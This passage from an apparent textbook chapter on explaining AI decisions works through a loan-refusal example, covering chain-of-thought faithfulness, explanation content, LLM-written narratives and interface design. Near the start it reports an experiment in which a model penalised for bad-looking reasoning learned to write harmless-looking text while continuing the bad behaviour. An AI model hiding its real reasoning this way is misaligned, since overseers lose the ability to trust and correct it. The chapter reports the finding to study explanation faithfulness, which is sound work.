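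Barez and colleagues defend holding chain-of-thought to this standard, even though people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. They argue that in critical fields we can check people's reasons against documents and other evidence, while people often use chain-of-thought without any such check. Developers can also train a model to give false reasons, even by accident. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, a model penalised for reasoning that looked bad learned to write harmless-looking text and continued the bad behaviour. A lender that fine-tunes its model on the refusal letters customers liked best would run a similar risk.

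Some researchers, however, hold that on hard problems the written steps are part of the computation, because the model can't reach the answer without them. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks and recommend testing it task by task. They also accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all such reasoning is faithful, and they also want causal tests alongside it, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

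Researchers disagree more sharply about self-knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations involve introspection, since a model writes them by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of a model's own explanations as a sign that it has some privileged information about itself. But their result may not require introspection, because a model that gives a lot of weight to age may also tend to mention age whenever it writes about a diagnosis.

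Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose having qualified experts verify the outputs of opaque models instead of explaining the models to users. Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat self-explanations as arguments that a person can weigh. For example, a doctor can judge whether the evidence cited for a diagnosis is good, regardless of why the model cited it. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which limits the usefulness of this approach.

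It doesn't help much with a refusal letter, which should give the lender's actual reasons, not just good ones. If the branch manager's note decided the case, a letter that mentions only debts is wrong for this purpose, and it matters little whether we call it unfaithful or only incomplete. A developer looking for faults can be less strict, because explanations that mention the note even a quarter of the time give them something to investigate.

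### Labelling what people see

The lender can avoid much of the problem by leaving the decision to a scorecard or the trees and using the language model only to reword tested findings. If the language model does decide, the lender should label every statement it shows with the layer it came from and the check it passed. The example below, which uses invented test results, shows what an officer might see on screen for the applicant with three missed payments.

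| Statement | Where it came from | Check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" | Model | Ten runs on the same file gave nine refusals | Model output, 9 runs in 10 |
| "With no missed payments, the answer would be to approve" | Explanation method, by changing the file | Ten runs on the changed file gave ten approvals | Tested on this case |
| "The debts are high for this income" | Reasoning written before the answer | Reversing the sentence changed the answer in two runs out of ten | Model's reasoning, little measured effect |
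| "We also considered the applicant's job history" | Reply to a question in the chat | None | Generated text, unchecked |

Only the second statement is ready for a letter to the applicant. The third may be true, but the lender should rerun the file with lower debts before using it. The last sounds as reasonable as the others, but the application contains no job history.

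## Deciding what an explanation should say

An explanation can pass every check against the model and still be useless to the person who receives it. For the refused applicant, the lender has an attribution of +5 for income, −15 for debts and −20 for missed payments. The lender has also rerun the trees twice, getting a passing score of 54 with no missed payments and a failing score of 50 with debts of 6,000. Somebody has to decide which of these results to give the applicant, which to give the loan officer, and what to add.

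### How people explain things to each other

Much of the thinking about explanation content goes back to Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people's explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller et al., 2017) gives the general form of a contrastive question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead. People often leave the foil unsaid. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" probably means "rather than approve me", and the answer is that they were 22 points short of the pass mark. But they might be comparing the refusal with last year's application, which the lender approved, and then the answer is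 whatever has changed since. Knowing the foil makes the explainer's job easier because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990, an explanation then only has to cover the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

People also select one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and they tend to pick whatever is abnormal. In the loan case that would be the missed payments, if most applicants have none. This selection is often biased, however. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point to research on impression management, which is how people influence what others think of them by controlling information. A lender could be tempted to do the same by naming the missed payments, which look like the applicant's own fault, and leaving out a factor that is harder to defend. It has much more room to do this with a model that has thirty inputs than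 with one that has three.

Explanations are social in that the explainer fits them to what the listener believes and wants to know. The applicant probably remembers missing three payments, but may not know that a clean record alone would have been enough, or that the model penalises missed payments more heavily when debts are high.

These findings describe how people explain things to each other, and a lender shouldn't always do the same. People can leave out a reason the listener already knows, but a lender that has to give the principal reasons for a refusal must include them even if the applicant already knows them.

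### Starting from the question

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) suggest choosing an explanation's content by starting with the questions users ask. (Miller here is Sarah Miller of IBM, not Tim Miller.) They listed the questions that existing explanation methods can answer, added others about a model's data, output and performance, and interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM. The practitioners first wrote down what their own users asked, then went through the prepared questions. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which the prepared categories covered 124. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that didn't apply to AI products in general and sorted the remaining 24 into five new kinds of question.

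The practitioners also described how people use the answers. One worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, the user can do nothing about the delay, but a quick phone call might fix a small problem. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the user needs to know the reason to decide whether to call.

For the loan, the question types lead to different content:

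| Question type | In the loan case | What the answer should contain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | "Why is the score 30?" | The one or two largest reasons, and the applicant used for comparison | Attribution |
| Why not? | "Why didn't I pass, with my income?" | What stood between this application and approval | Counterfactual, or an attribution with a reference at the pass mark |
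| What if? | "What if I owed only 6,000?" | The new result: 50, still a refusal | One more run of the model |
| How to be that? | "What would get me approved?" | Changes the applicant can make, each tested | Counterfactual search with limits |
| How to still be this? | "How much more could I borrow and still pass?" (from an approved customer) | The range within which the result holds | Several runs |
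| How? | "What does the model generally look for?" | The main patterns across all applications | Global explanation |
| Input, output, performance | "What data do you use, what does 30 mean, and how often are you wrong?" | Sources, gaps, the meaning of the score, error rates | Records and tests of the model |

The last row, which covers questions about the output, needs no explanation method. According to Liao and colleagues, algorithmic research often neglects these questions, but users asked them frequently. Their interviewees were designers at one company reporting what users wanted, so a lender should treat the list as a starting point. The lender can collect better questions from its own complaint letters.

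### When a counterfactual helps an applicant

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches six groups of methods to audiences and recommends only counterfactuals for people affected by a decision. The loan case shows that this recommendation depends on which counterfactual the lender chooses.

"With no missed payments, you would have passed" is true, but the applicant can't go back and make the payments. It is still useful, because the applicant learns that the three missed payments on record decided the case. If one of them is a bank's mistake, the applicant has good reason to challenge it. The lender shouldn't promise that one correction would be enough, since it hasn't run the model with two missed payments.

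The applicant can reduce their debts, but repaying 12,000 would only bring the score to 50. A higher income looks even less promising, because with these debts and missed payments, the 6,000 that the applicant earns above the reference applicant adds only 4 points, raising the score from 26 to 30.

No single change tested so far is both possible and sufficient, so the lender should try combinations before writing the letter, such as debts of 6,000 with one or two missed payments. The applicant could reach such a combination by waiting, but only if old missed payments eventually stop counting. That depends on how the lender defines the missed-payments input. The model's output doesn't include this definition, so someone who knows the lending rules has to supply it.

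Even a change tested on the current model may not lead to approval later. The lender retrains its trees, so an applicant who takes two years to repay a debt will face a different model. A letter can honestly describe what would have changed this decision, but it should not promise approval to an applicant who makes that change.

### One set of numbers, three messages

The loan officer wants to know whether to rely on the score. A short note could read:

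> The applicant scored 30, and the pass mark is 52. The reference applicant scores 60. Relative to that score, three missed payments took off 20 points, debts of 18,000 took off 15, and income added 5. Debts and missed payments affect the score more together than separately. The model has no information about why the applicant missed the payments or whether they have savings.

The last sentence may be the most useful one, because it tells the officer where to look for a reason to override the score.

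The applicant doesn't need the points:

> We turned down your application mainly because your record shows three missed payments and you owe 18,000. With no missed payments and everything else the same, you would have reached our pass mark. Owing 6,000 instead of 18,000 would not have been enough by itself. Could you please check the three missed payments listed below? If you tell us that any is wrong, we will assess your application again.

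The same results could also produce this letter:

> Your score was 22 points too low. You lost 20 points for missed payments and 15 for your debts. We take missed payments as a sign that someone is struggling to manage their money. You can improve your chances by paying off debt, and we would be glad to hear from you again once you owe 6,000 or less.

Every number in the second letter is right, and paying off debt would raise the score. But the applicant will wrongly think a clean record would restore only 20 points, and will then see less reason to check the three entries, which is the most useful thing they could do today.

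The invitation to reapply once the debt is down to 6,000 is worse. It suggests that this level of debt would be approved, so the applicant may spend years repaying 12,000 only to score 50. The letter also leaves out the reference applicant, although the 15 points are measured against that applicant's debt of 6,000. And the writer made up the sentence about struggling with money, rather than taking it from the model, to make the refusal sound reasonable.

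Checking the letter against the attribution would reveal no wrong figures. The reviewer also has to work out what a reader will conclude from each sentence and check that conclusion against the model.

### How much to include

The same test helps decide how long an explanation should be. A brief explanation is sound enough if the missing parts wouldn't change what the reader believes about the decision or does next. The applicant's letter leaves out the 5 points for income, which doesn't lead to a false conclusion. It has to include the result for lower debts, because most people who read that their debts counted against them will assume that repaying the debts would solve the problem.

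One IBM designer said the aim was to give enough information to be trustworthy "without overwhelming the user". Another warned that a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent" if it showed odd cases or reasoning that some users considered wrong. This worry is fair for a designer who wants people to adopt the product, but a loan officer should see reasoning that looks wrong, because it may be wrong.

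Professionals may also want more explanation for some cases than for others. Eight of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted several types of explanation together. Most thought SHAP was good for a quick overview and often enough, with counterfactuals available when a prediction seemed doubtful. Similarly, a loan officer could see only the main reasons for a clear refusal, but also see the extra runs of the model for a score near 52.

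Uncertainty is harder to put into words. A designer in the IBM study called a confidence of 67% "a stupid and hard to use metric", because people don't talk to each other like that. But leaving out uncertainty could harm decisions more than leaving out reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, describe an earlier experiment in which information about a model's uncertainty improved people's decisions compared with the prediction alone. In another experiment, adding an explanation to the prediction did not improve decisions.

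The lender could express uncertainty as a frequency, such as how many past borrowers with a similar score repaid. But it may have almost no past borrowers with a score of 30, because it refuses applicants with that score. The officer should then write in the note that the lender has little experience of loans at this score, which is more honest than giving a percentage.

### Knowledge the model never used

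Readers often need facts that no explanation method can produce. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built software that sends SHAP results to ChatGPT, along with feature descriptions and some background, and asks for a plain-language explanation. For a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, the text explained that AST is an enzyme found in the liver and muscles, that high levels might indicate liver damage, and that AST was very important to the model.

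A patient who has never heard of AST needs the first two facts, but they come from medicine, and only the third comes from the model. A bar chart of average influence shows how much AST mattered overall, but not whether high values raised the predicted risk. Most readers will combine the facts and conclude that the model treats high AST as a sign of damage, which is probably true, but the chart doesn't establish it.

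*Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a distinction between "ML narratives", which describe how the model reached its output, and "domain narratives", which describe the outcome in terms of real events. A lender can use both if it keeps them apart. "The model took off points for three missed payments" is an ML narrative, while "We count missed payments because borrowers with several of them have defaulted more often" is a domain narrative, and the lender needs its own evidence for it. The invented sentence about struggling with money mixed the two.

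A language model that writes the explanation can also misdescribe the model being explained. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the SHAP chart symbols for the average prediction and the prediction being explained, so they added definitions to the prompt. Chao and colleagues used language models to write stories about predicted house prices. One story attributed a "higher prediction" to key factors such as the number of rooms, the share of poorer residents and the pupil-teacher ratio. The reported contributions of these features were −1.77, +1.02 and +0.75, so the number of rooms had lowered the prediction and the three contributions added up to zero.

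### What added explanations did for clinicians

Medicine has some of the most direct tests of explanation content, because researchers can give clinicians the same prediction with and without an explanation. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (2022), about patients with the nerve disease ALS, concluded that clinicians could not understand SHAP values well enough without additional verbal explanation, which gave reason to expect that adding one would help.

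In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians judged a model's output alone and then with an explanation. The explanation didn't significantly change their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding the recommendation. It came closest to a significant effect on whether they thought the tool would help in cases where they felt less confident (p = 0.056). Between 57% and 74% had already responded positively to the output alone, depending on the question, so the explanation had limited room to improve their opinions. Less experienced clinicians found the tool more helpful than experienced ones did, even without an explanation.

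A larger study in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 compared kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses of skin conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that participants saw the prediction with a confidence score alone, or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, 623 lay people distinguished melanomas from moles in one experiment, and 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students chose among four skin diseases in the other. The written explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI blindly, and were harmful for the doctors too.

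Comparing a heat map with a written explanation changes the format as well as the content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tried to separate the two with members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with a method called Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. Once the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. People seem to have preferred text, whichever method produced the explanation. A lender that tests a written reason against a SHAP chart could easily mistake a benefit of the format for a benefit of the new content.

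### Narratives written by language models

Several studies from 2026 tested whether explanations written by language models help people, and their results seem to conflict. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* used GPT-5.6 Sol to explain seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and one about credit risk. Chao and colleagues compared their stories about house prices with SHAP plots. Marusich and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from GPT-4o, whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) generated narratives from SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use, and used other runs of language models in place of human readers.

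| Study | Who judged | What differed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | 128 people, each with and without text | Chart alone, or chart with text | Self-rated understanding and trust, from 1 to 5 | Understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, trust from 3.76 to 4.01 |
| Chao and colleagues | Respondents to 379 questionnaires | SHAP plot, or story with SHAP plot | Ratings, from 1 to 5 | Ease of understanding rose by about 0.15 |
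| Marusich and colleagues | 320 people, in eight groups of 40 | Prediction alone, or with neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive text | Correct decisions, and how often people followed the AI | No significant change in accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with neutral text (p = 0.03) |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Two language models, 2,730 judgments | SHAP values and other data, with or without a narrative | Correct answers on five tasks | No significant gain on any task, and worse detection of unreliable forecasts |

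These results can all be true, because the first two studies asked people how well they understood and the other two checked their answers. A narrative can make a chart easier to read without helping anyone judge whether the model is right, because it gives reasons even for a wrong prediction. This is consistent with Marusich and colleagues' exploratory analysis, in which people who read an explanation followed the AI more often. Much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

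Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Martens and colleagues turned SHAP results into stories. People who read the stories did much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning, but they didn't agree with its decisions any more or less often. The improvement in understanding is therefore probably real, at least in part. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what counted against them, but an officer who has to notice when a score of 30 is wrong needs other information, such as the fact that the model ignores savings.

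The explanations may also account for less of the higher ratings than it seems. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* instructed its language model to mention improvements in accuracy when available and to end with the benefits for users. In an example about faulty circuit boards, participants read that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This improvement is a good reason to trust the system whether or not one understands the chart, but people who saw only the chart weren't told about it. In Chao and colleagues' survey, 85.6% of respondents found the stories answering "why not?" questions useful. The story with the three contributions that cancel out was of this kind, and none of the survey's questions would have revealed the mistake.

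Studies without a comparison group provide even weaker evidence. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with a language model increased their trust, but nobody rated the prediction alone.

The negative results also have limitations. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o explained its own predictions, so the texts were closer to self-explanations than to narratives of SHAP output. Lukassen and colleagues did use SHAP, but they used the same two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as both writers and readers. A language model that already has the SHAP values may gain little from a paraphrase, whereas many people can't interpret the values themselves.

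Lukassen and colleagues also claim that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but their evidence is weak. In the first experiment, the SHAP values and performance figures raised confidence, and adding the narrative didn't significantly raise it further. In the second, a narrative about the wrong week raised it only from 3.81 to 3.90 out of 5 (p = 0.051).

In their last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues changed the past consumption figures to unseasonable extremes and had the forecasting model and SHAP process them as usual. The narratives described the resulting attributions as if nothing were odd. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. In lending, a clerk might enter an applicant's debts as 180,000 instead of 18,000, and a narrative would fluently explain that high debts had lowered the score. Lukassen and colleagues suggest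 showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative. The lender can produce this warning without a language model by comparing each figure with the range in its past applications.

It is less clear whether the story form itself helps. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people either a direct text or a story about the same causal diagrams, with matched facts and lengths within 10% of each other. Their main analysis estimated that the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story (uncertainty range 0.34 to 7.10), and a second analysis estimated 1.89 times (1.02 to 3.48). The story may have helped, most clearly with questions about which variables to adjust for, but the estimates are too uncertain to show by how much.

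In another study by the same researchers, 24 people could switch between the diagram, the direct text and the story. They got the structure from the diagram and the numbers, and turned to text when they were unsure of a direction, didn't know how something worked or saw several competing paths. The direct text helped them confirm details, and the story helped with unfamiliar subjects. A loan officer already knows how debts work and would probably get more from two plain sentences, while a first-time applicant might find a short worked example easier to follow.

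## Designing the interface that delivers explanations

The officer's note and the applicant's letter are only text, so someone still has to decide where and when in the work the officer sees the note, and what the officer can do if it leaves a question unanswered. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, define an explanation user interface as all the outputs of an explainable system that a user can directly interact with. They adopt the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's distinction between explanatory interfaces, which convey one explanation, and exploratory interfaces, which let users investigate the model's behaviour themselves. Exploratory interfaces work best when users have control over the inputs, as a loan applicant has over their debts.

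Researchers mostly build explanation interfaces that respond to the user. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers and counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. It found 76 uses of visual explanations, 50 of text and only three of audio.

### One finding in four forms

Suppose the lender wants to explain that owing 6,000 instead of 18,000 would have raised the applicant's score from 30 to only 50, below the pass mark of 52. A chart could show bars at 30 and 50, with a line at 52. The lender could instead write a sentence stating that owing 6,000 would not have been enough by itself. With a what-if control, the applicant drags a slider from 18,000 to 6,000 and watches the score rise to 50. In a dialogue, the applicant types "What if I paid off 12,000?" and reads the answer.

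All four use the same run of the model, but they suit different people. The sentence reaches applicants who wouldn't think to ask. The chart shows how close 50 is to the pass mark, which the sentence leaves out. The slider also lets applicants answer questions the lender didn't foresee, such as what happens at 3,000, but it only helps those who try it. The dialogue requires applicants to know what they want to ask.

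Letting people explore a model can help them understand it, but it takes time. Chromik and Butz describe an experiment in which people could freely change a university applicant's details and see how the predicted admission decision changed. They understood the model better than people without this control, but needed longer. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* reports a similar pattern across 48 studies. People found interactive explanations more useful, and the explanations improved the joint performance of person and AI, but they took longer, and findings were mixed on whether they required more mental effort.

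### When to show an explanation

An officer could see an explanation with every score, only on request, or only when something in the file needs attention. People soon learn to skip an explanation that appears every time. The heart-failure prototype in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* alerts a cardiologist only when the predicted risk exceeds 67%, and cardiologists can change that threshold if they get too many alerts.

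The lender could similarly open the explanation automatically for scores close to 52 and keep it behind a button for the rest. The explanation should also open automatically for unusual inputs, since a mistyped debt figure can make an application look like a clear refusal.

The first few cases a user sees need particular care. Chromik and Butz cite research in which people who got a good first impression of a system tended to trust it too much, while those who got a bad one formed a less accurate picture of how it worked. A lender can choose which files officers use to learn the system, and should include some that the model gets wrong.

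### How much at first, and how much on request

Interface designers use the term "progressive disclosure" for showing a short version first and giving more detail to people who ask. In one music recommender that Chromik and Butz describe, a "Why?" button opens a simple bar chart. Another button opens a scatter plot that compares several recommendations on several attributes.

The clinicians interviewed about the heart-failure prototype wanted something similar. The 15 participants, 12 of them cardiologists, saw three explanations of the same patient's risk: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short if-then rule from a method called Anchors. Twelve ranked the bar chart first. Ten ranked the rule last, mostly because it included only two blood values and gave them no new information. One cardiologist asked for the chart to "pop up by default", with the counterfactuals a click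 away.

Participants had trouble reading the counterfactual table, which justifies putting it on the second level. Seven found it dense or slow to read. Six initially thought its three rows were successive measurements of one patient rather than separate what-if cases, although the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. Several also wanted the bar chart to show the normal range next to each value, which no explanation method supplies.

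These interviews don't establish that attributions are better than counterfactuals. Participants saw the attribution as a coloured chart and the counterfactuals as a table of numbers, so they may simply have preferred charts to tables. They also judged only one static example of each, and the researchers didn't test whether any of the three improved a decision.

In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik built an interface that showed the detail first, for private lenders on an imaginary lending platform. It looked like a spreadsheet, with cells in red where a value raised the risk of default and green where it lowered the risk. Box plots showed how much each value had contributed across many earlier predictions, and users could hover over a cell to read a plain-language explanation. Sixteen people with degrees explored the interface for 10 to 15 minutes and then predicted the model's output for six loan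 requests.

Six participants did worse than random guessing. Eleven believed they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven made better-than-random predictions. Participants found the screen overwhelming at first but liked the simple wording of the text, and one asked for a summary of each loan request. The design put the densest material on the first level and the sentences behind it, roughly the reverse of what the clinicians asked for.

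Staged disclosure can also hide information. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) describes "dark patterns" of explanation, designs that serve the company at the reader's expense. One makes a useful explanation so laborious to reach that people give up, as when an applicant has to open three pages to find the missed payments. Another buries the explanation in long technical text. The main reasons, the records behind them and the way to contest the decision all belong on the first page.

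### Which format

Studies of explanation content suggest that members of the public often prefer text to charts. The clinicians preferred visualizations, and one said that "in everyday practice, visualization beats text". The two findings are compatible because the clinicians read laboratory charts all day and have little time. A loan officer is probably more like the clinicians in this respect, and a loan applicant more like the public.

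Using both charts and text is often safer than choosing one. Chromik and Butz recommend adding sentences to charts, and cite a study in which chess players improved when the interface highlighted squares and explained the reasoning in words, but not when it only highlighted squares.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why a classifier judged a product review to be fake. One highlighted the influential words. The other was a written explanation from a language model, which the researchers had instructed to use the cues that ten interviewees said they looked for, such as whether a review describes real experience. The 166 participants rated the written explanation higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with the decision.

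The two versions differed in content as well as format, and the researchers say the versions were not equivalent competitors. The method is also designed more to produce plausible reasons than faithful ones. That may be acceptable when a shopper is deciding whether to believe a review, but not in a refusal letter.

When an interface combines formats, two correct displays can appear to contradict each other. The officer's bar chart shows −20 for missed payments, but the what-if control next to it shows that a clean record would add 24 points. The screen has to include a note that the two measure different things, or the officer will suspect a bug.

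Specialists can benefit from seeing where explanations contradict each other. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME side by side with rules extracted from the same model, and tests the display on several datasets, including one on German credit. Three specialists found it helpful for spotting influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules to the attributions. Such a display suits the lender's validators better than its loan officers.

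Colours need to mean the same thing across screens. In Chromik's spreadsheet, red means a higher risk of default, but in XALIGN it marks values that count towards whichever class the user has selected. If the user selects "good credit", red marks values that favour the applicant.

### What people can question or correct

A what-if control implies that the user could make the change. Some clinicians objected to counterfactuals for this reason. One pointed out that nobody can directly influence NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. Another feared that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin "might prompt someone to give a transfusion", which would be the wrong treatment. The lender should give the applicant a slider for debts but not for missed payments. Beside each missed payment, it can put a button labelled "This is wrong" to start a correction of the record.

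What a person may correct depends on their role. The applicant can dispute a record or the decision, the loan officer can override a score, and developers can change the model. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called SemanticLens, which a specialist used to examine why an image model had misclassified a melanoma. The component that had contributed most responded to text in the image. When the specialist suppressed it, the prediction changed back to melanoma. A loan officer shouldn't have this power, because they would in effect be using a different model for each applicant.

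Conversation seems the most natural way to ask questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanations with 306 people, who judged from eleven features whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Some participants got a dashboard of explanations and others a conversational assistant. The assistant offered set questions, each tied to an explanation method. Asking for the most important features produced a SHAP chart, and asking for the smallest change that would flip the prediction produced a counterfactual. Another version used language models so that people could type freely and get more fluent replies.

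The conversation improved understanding and trust slightly compared with the dashboard. But people followed the AI's wrong advice too often with both, and the language models made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that interactive explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a complicated system better than they do. For a lender, the assistant with set questions is the better starting point because every answer comes from a method someone has checked.

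### Making people think before they accept advice

An officer who sees "30" and a neat chart may agree without reading the file. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs they call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt this habit. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, and some of its suggestions were wrong.

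| Design | What the participant experienced |
|---|---|
| Plain explanation | Suggestion and explanation visible at once |
| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | Suggestion hidden until the participant clicked for it |
| Decide first | Participant chose alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer |
| Wait | A 30-second message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion |

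A further group worked without AI. The last three designs in the table significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the first two, but didn't eliminate it. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A lender that chose the interface its officers liked best would probably let more errors through.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the forcing designs than people who don't, so the officers most inclined to accept a score without thinking may benefit least.

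Making an initial decision alone doesn't stop people from relying too much on an AI. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues did so, and they still over-relied on the AI afterwards. The experiment can't show whether this step reduced the problem, because there was no comparison group that skipped it.

The added time is easiest to estimate for the waiting design. A 30-second wait per file takes half an hour a day from an officer who handles 60 files. It also requires a small lie, because a tree-based model doesn't need 30 seconds to process a file. Having officers decide before they see the model's output takes time too, but they spend it on work the lender wants done anyway. To limit that time, the lender could require it only for files with borderline scores and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, officers would learn that being asked to decide first means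 the score is borderline.

### Two screens for the loan

The loan officer's screen could work in four steps:

1. The application appears with its income of 42,000, debts of 18,000 and three dated missed payments, but no score. The officer chooses "approve", "refuse" or "not sure".
2. The score of 30 appears beside the pass mark of 52. A chart starts at the reference applicant's 60, steps down 20 for missed payments and 15 for debts, and steps up 5 for income. A line below it says that the model knows nothing about savings or why the applicant missed the payments. If any figure is outside the usual range, a warning appears above the chart.
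3. A "Test a change" button opens two results, "no missed payments: 54, pass" and "debts of 6,000: 50, fail". Each has its own heading, so that nobody reads them as a sequence. The officer can also enter other figures.
4. The officer confirms or changes the decision and gives a reason. The screen asks for a reason either way, because asking only officers who disagree with the model would make agreement the easier choice.

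The applicant's screen opens with the decision and the short letter, without a chart. Below the letter are the three missed payments, each with its creditor, date and the "This is wrong" button. A slider lets the applicant see whether the application would have passed with lower debts. The result is labelled as a description of this decision, not an offer. The screen gives the name and number of someone who can review the case. Applicants who don't use the website get the same information by post, with results for a few lower debt levels in place of the slider.

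### What the screens demand of the software

Each button on these screens needs working software behind it, so Labarta and colleagues argue that explanation is partly a problem of software architecture. Their X-SYS design divides an explanation system into five components.

| Component | Its job in the loan system | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interface services | Draw the screens and keep track of what each person has opened | An officer who returns to a file has to start again |
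| Explanation services | Run TreeSHAP and the counterfactual search | The score arrives without reasons |
| Model services | Score applications with an identified version of the trees | A what-if result comes from a different model than the decision |
| Data services | Store applications, reference applicants and past explanations | Nobody can reproduce an explanation in a dispute |
| Orchestration and governance | Pass requests between the others, control access and keep the audit log | An officer sees records meant only for auditors |

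The design has four goals. Scalability means the system can serve one developer or many applicants, auditors and officers at once. Traceability means the lender can find out which model, data and settings produced an explanation. Responsiveness means the system answers quickly enough not to interrupt the user's thinking, which requires a response within about one second according to Labarta and colleagues. Adaptability means engineers can add an explanation method without rebuilding the screens.

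A one-second target is compatible with the evidence for making people wait, because the wait helps before the officer sees the advice, while the target applies afterwards, when the officer is testing ideas. An officer who has to wait 30 seconds for each what-if result will stop requesting them.

SemanticLens is fast because it does the heavy computation in advance. The lender could likewise calculate the attribution and the standard counterfactuals as soon as the trees have scored an application, so that only the slider has to run live.

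The five components also allow different people to have different access to the same system. In the loan case, a developer could inspect the model's internals, an auditor could open any past decision, an officer could open only current files, and an applicant could open only their own file. Limiting the number of requests would make it harder to copy the model by moving the applicant's slider thousands of times.

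Labarta and colleagues have built only one system with this architecture, for image models. They acknowledge that they haven't shown it works in other fields or helps designers, and that nobody has yet measured the four qualities under realistic use. A small lender can run all five components as one program and use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten anything.

### Who builds the interface, and how it goes wrong

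According to Chromik and Butz, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions doesn't cover how to present an explanation, and advises organisations to draw on interface designers. The lender also needs credit specialists and software engineers. An interaction designer is likely to notice that rows in a table look like a sequence, and a credit specialist is likely to notice that a slider offers a change no borrower can make. An engineer will ask where the slider's scores come from.

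One expert's approval of the examples isn't enough. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, checked the heart-failure examples for plausibility before the interviews, but one participant still objected that a sodium level of 155 "would be incompatible with life".

A common failure is a stale explanation. Suppose a bank withdraws one of the missed payments and the lender rescores the application, but the screen still shows the stored chart with −20 for three missed payments. Or suppose the lender retrains its trees, and the slider now describes a model that didn't make the decision. The system should store each explanation with the versions of the model, data and reference applicant that produced it, and should not display it beside a score from different versions. It should keep the old explanation, with its date, in case someone disputes the original refusal.

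False confidence is harder to detect because the people who have it don't complain. In two studies with 40 and 107 participants, Chromik and colleagues showed people Shapley explanations and asked them several times how well they understood the system. On average, their ratings fell as they tried to explain the system or predict its output. People who relied on quick impressions spent less time and understood less than those who worked through the explanations, but rated their understanding higher. Chromik and Butz also mention a study in which explanations with no content gave users a comforting sense of understanding.

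A well-designed screen can therefore please its users without informing them, and researchers may not notice. The studies that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed measured trust 33 times and task performance 14 times. As a partial remedy, the lender can hide the score on a few practice files during training and ask officers to predict it from the rest of the screen. Officers whose predictions are far off will find out that they understood less than they thought.

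## Testing explanations with people

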